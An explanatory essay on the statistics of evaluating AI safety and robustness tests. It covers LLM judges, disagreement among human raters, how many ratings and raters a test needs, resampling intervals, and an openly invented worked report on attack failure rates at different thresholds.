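Testers usually validate an automated judge by comparing its labels with the majority label from several human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method can select the wrong judge when more than one label is reasonable. One reason is that raters must choose a single label even if they find two equally defensible.

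Suppose 100 people read the pizza headline. Thirty think only "harmful" is right, 30 think only "safe" is right, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all choose "safe" when forced to pick one, only 30% of people call the headline harmful, although 70% consider that label reasonable. An automated judge with the same 30/30/40 split might choose "harmful" whenever either label is acceptable, and so choose it 70% of the time. The judge would look badly wrong, even though it differs from people only in which label it picks when both are acceptable.

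Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal all the labels a rater finds reasonable, even if no rater ever makes a mistake. The remedy is to let raters select every such label, or to add an option such as "either". In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

They then propose testing whether the judge would make the same decisions as people about what to block. This requires choosing how many people must find "toxic" a reasonable label before a comment is blocked, a choice they call a "policy determination". They ran the test on five language models, using online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The dataset doesn't record how many of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions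 about that number. The table shows how often two of the models made the same decision as people.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Validating against the majority label led to choosing Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row. If the true share were 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would be about a third worse than Mistral Small.

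The table shows that the choice of judge can depend on something the raters were never asked. It doesn't show that Mistral Small is good at telling which comments are toxic. A program that called every comment toxic would produce the same pattern, because more comments count as toxic as the assumed share rises.

### Carrying the disagreement into the score

Even a well-chosen judge gives each output one verdict, so the final score treats a 60–40 split like a unanimous vote. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) study a similar problem in dermatology, where specialists can disagree about a diagnosis. They distinguish uncertainty caused by unreliable annotations from uncertainty that remains because the available information is limited. They warn that ignoring both can make a system look better than it will prove to be.

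*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), a related paper by the same lead author, replaces the single voted label with several labels drawn at random according to how plausible each is given the experts' opinions. The paper uses these labels to calibrate a system that lists possible skin conditions, so that the list contains the right one a stated share of the time, known as coverage. When the researchers calibrated the system to voted labels for 72% coverage, its coverage measured against the experts' own annotations fell short by 10% on average. Calibrating with several drawn labels eliminated this shortfall.

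Testers could score attacks in a similar way. The invented Model B from earlier gave 2 outputs in 100 that 95% of people call harmful and 30 that 40% call harmful. Testers could randomly label each output harmful or harmless, using the share of people who call it harmful as the probability. If they repeated this many times, the failure rate would average about 14%, and most results would fall between 9% and 19%.

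That range makes sense if each output has a true label that nobody knows for certain, but it can mislead when people apply different standards. If the same 40% of people object to all 30 contested outputs, the failure rate is about 32% by their standard and about 2% by everyone else's, and hardly anyone would put it at 14%. When measuring harm, it is therefore better to sample people at random, keeping each person's labels together, than to sample labels separately.

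### More outputs or more raters?

Testers with a fixed budget can collect a few ratings for many outputs or many ratings for a few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice with simulated ratings that resembled real datasets. It examined how much data a test needed to distinguish a simulated model that matched people's ratings as well as possible from one that was slightly worse. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures. With 1,000 items, a test that compared average ratings needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total.

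*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that much smaller budgets can be enough if testers divide them well. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably separated two simulated models, one of which had 30% noise mixed into its ratings. "Majority label" means checking how often a model matches the most common answer, and "full spread" means comparing the shares of people who chose each answer.

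| Dataset | Majority label | Full spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes from these results that testers who want only the majority label should rate more items, while those who want the range of opinion often need more than ten raters per item.

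But robustness testers shouldn't copy the last column. Five hundred ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. In the simulation, six were enough because the weaker model had noise added to every item. Real attacks may succeed on only a few goals, and a test of six goals could easily miss all of them.

There is also evidence that some comparisons benefit from rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. The experiment does not show how ten or more ratings per item would compare, and a tester needs that many to measure the size of a minority.

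The simulations also treated ratings of different items as independent, but the same people usually rate many items, so one strict rater affects many results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling whole raters as well as items. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. Tests that ignore who gave each rating can therefore make results seem much more certain than they are.

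### A worked report

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 attack goals, with 20 tries for each. An automated judge picks the worst reply for each goal, and the same 50 people then say whether the model should have withheld it. Before the test, the developer publishes this question, the method of recruiting raters and the thresholds. The results, all invented, are as follows:

- 49 of the 50 raters object to 6 replies.
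- 35 raters object to another 4.
- 20 raters object to another 20, and they are the same 20 people each time.
- Nobody objects to the remaining 170.

The table below gives the failure rate at four thresholds. To estimate how much each rate could vary by chance, the developer draws 200 goals at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. The developer repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the last column, the developer also draws 50 raters in the same way, using the resampling method of Pandita and colleagues.

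| Share who must object | Failure rate | Interval, goals only | Interval, goals and raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| 30% | 15% | 10–20% | 5–20% |
| 50% | 5% | 2–8% | 2–17% |
| 90% | 3% | 1–6% | 1–6% |

The choice of raters matters most at the 50% threshold. In about one draw in ten, the 20 strict raters fill at least half of the 50 places. All 20 contested replies then count as failures, and the rate jumps from about 5% to about 15%. An interval based only on goals would leave out this possibility. The choice of raters hardly affects the 90% row because nearly everyone objects to the same six replies.

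These intervals account for chance in the choice of goals and raters, but not for a stronger attack or mistakes by the automated judge that picked the replies. The developer should have people read a random sample of the replies the judge did not pick.

Nearly everyone may agree that a reply is harmful without thinking the harm is severe, so the report also needs a measure of severity. Suppose the raters say that two of the six most condemned replies give usable help with a serious violent crime, while the other four are crude insults. The developer should report the number of severe failures separately, two in this case, and describe them in general terms. Even if the test had found no severe failures, their true rate could have been as high as about 1.5%, because 200 goals are too few to rule out rare failures.

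Under majority vote, the model's attack success rate is 5%. A second model could have the same rate from ten mildly offensive jokes that 55% of people object to, with no other disputed replies and no severe failures. The second model's failure rate would be 5% at the first three thresholds and 0% at the last. A buyer who saw only the attack success rates would think the models equally safe. The full reports would show that the first model helped with two violent crimes and produced 20 replies that a large minority rejects.

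The developer might want a separate curve for each group of raters, particularly for the people the replies could harm most, but fifty raters are too few for this. If ten raters belong to a group and four of them object, the 95% interval for the share of the whole group who would object extends roughly 30 points either side of 40%.

### Cost and flattering thresholds

The test above takes 10,000 ratings, or about 83 hours of work at 30 seconds each. A large AI company may be able to afford that, but a PhD student, like many of the people interviewed, may not. Korn and Welty say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough to compare two models with a well-chosen measure, but their figure does not apply to a search for rare failures.

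Automated judges can reduce the number of outputs that people need to read. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, people could have read only the 12% of outputs that at least one judge had flagged and missed at most three of the 48 harmful ones. This works only if at least one judge can recognise the harm in question, so testers should also have people rate a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Even if a sample of 100 contains no harmful outputs, about 3% of all unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which is a lot for a fairly safe model.

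Large panels are expensive, so it makes sense to use them only for important claims, such as a public comparison of two products. But reporting the criterion, the cutoff and the number of tries costs almost nothing, so expense doesn't justify leaving them out.

A developer could also choose a threshold that makes its results look better. In the worked example, a company would rather advertise 5% than 15%. One practitioner in the interview study wrote the judge's instructions after looking through the model's outputs for patterns. That is sensible in a pilot, but if the same outputs also count towards the final score, the tester may unintentionally choose a convenient criterion.

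The best reply is to settle the criterion before testing. Wan and colleagues wrote their labelling guideline after a pilot and didn't change it once the main labelling began. A developer could do the same and publish the guideline with a date. If the test turns up a kind of output that the guideline doesn't cover, the developer can revise the guideline and report the result under both versions.

A developer that fixes the threshold early can still bias the result. It may already know from internal tests which threshold suits its model, and it can choose lenient raters or a narrow question. Publishing the failure rate at every threshold makes the choice of threshold much less important, because readers can look up the rate at the one they prefer. The choice of raters and question is harder to check from outside, so for high-stakes claims someone other than the developer should choose them.
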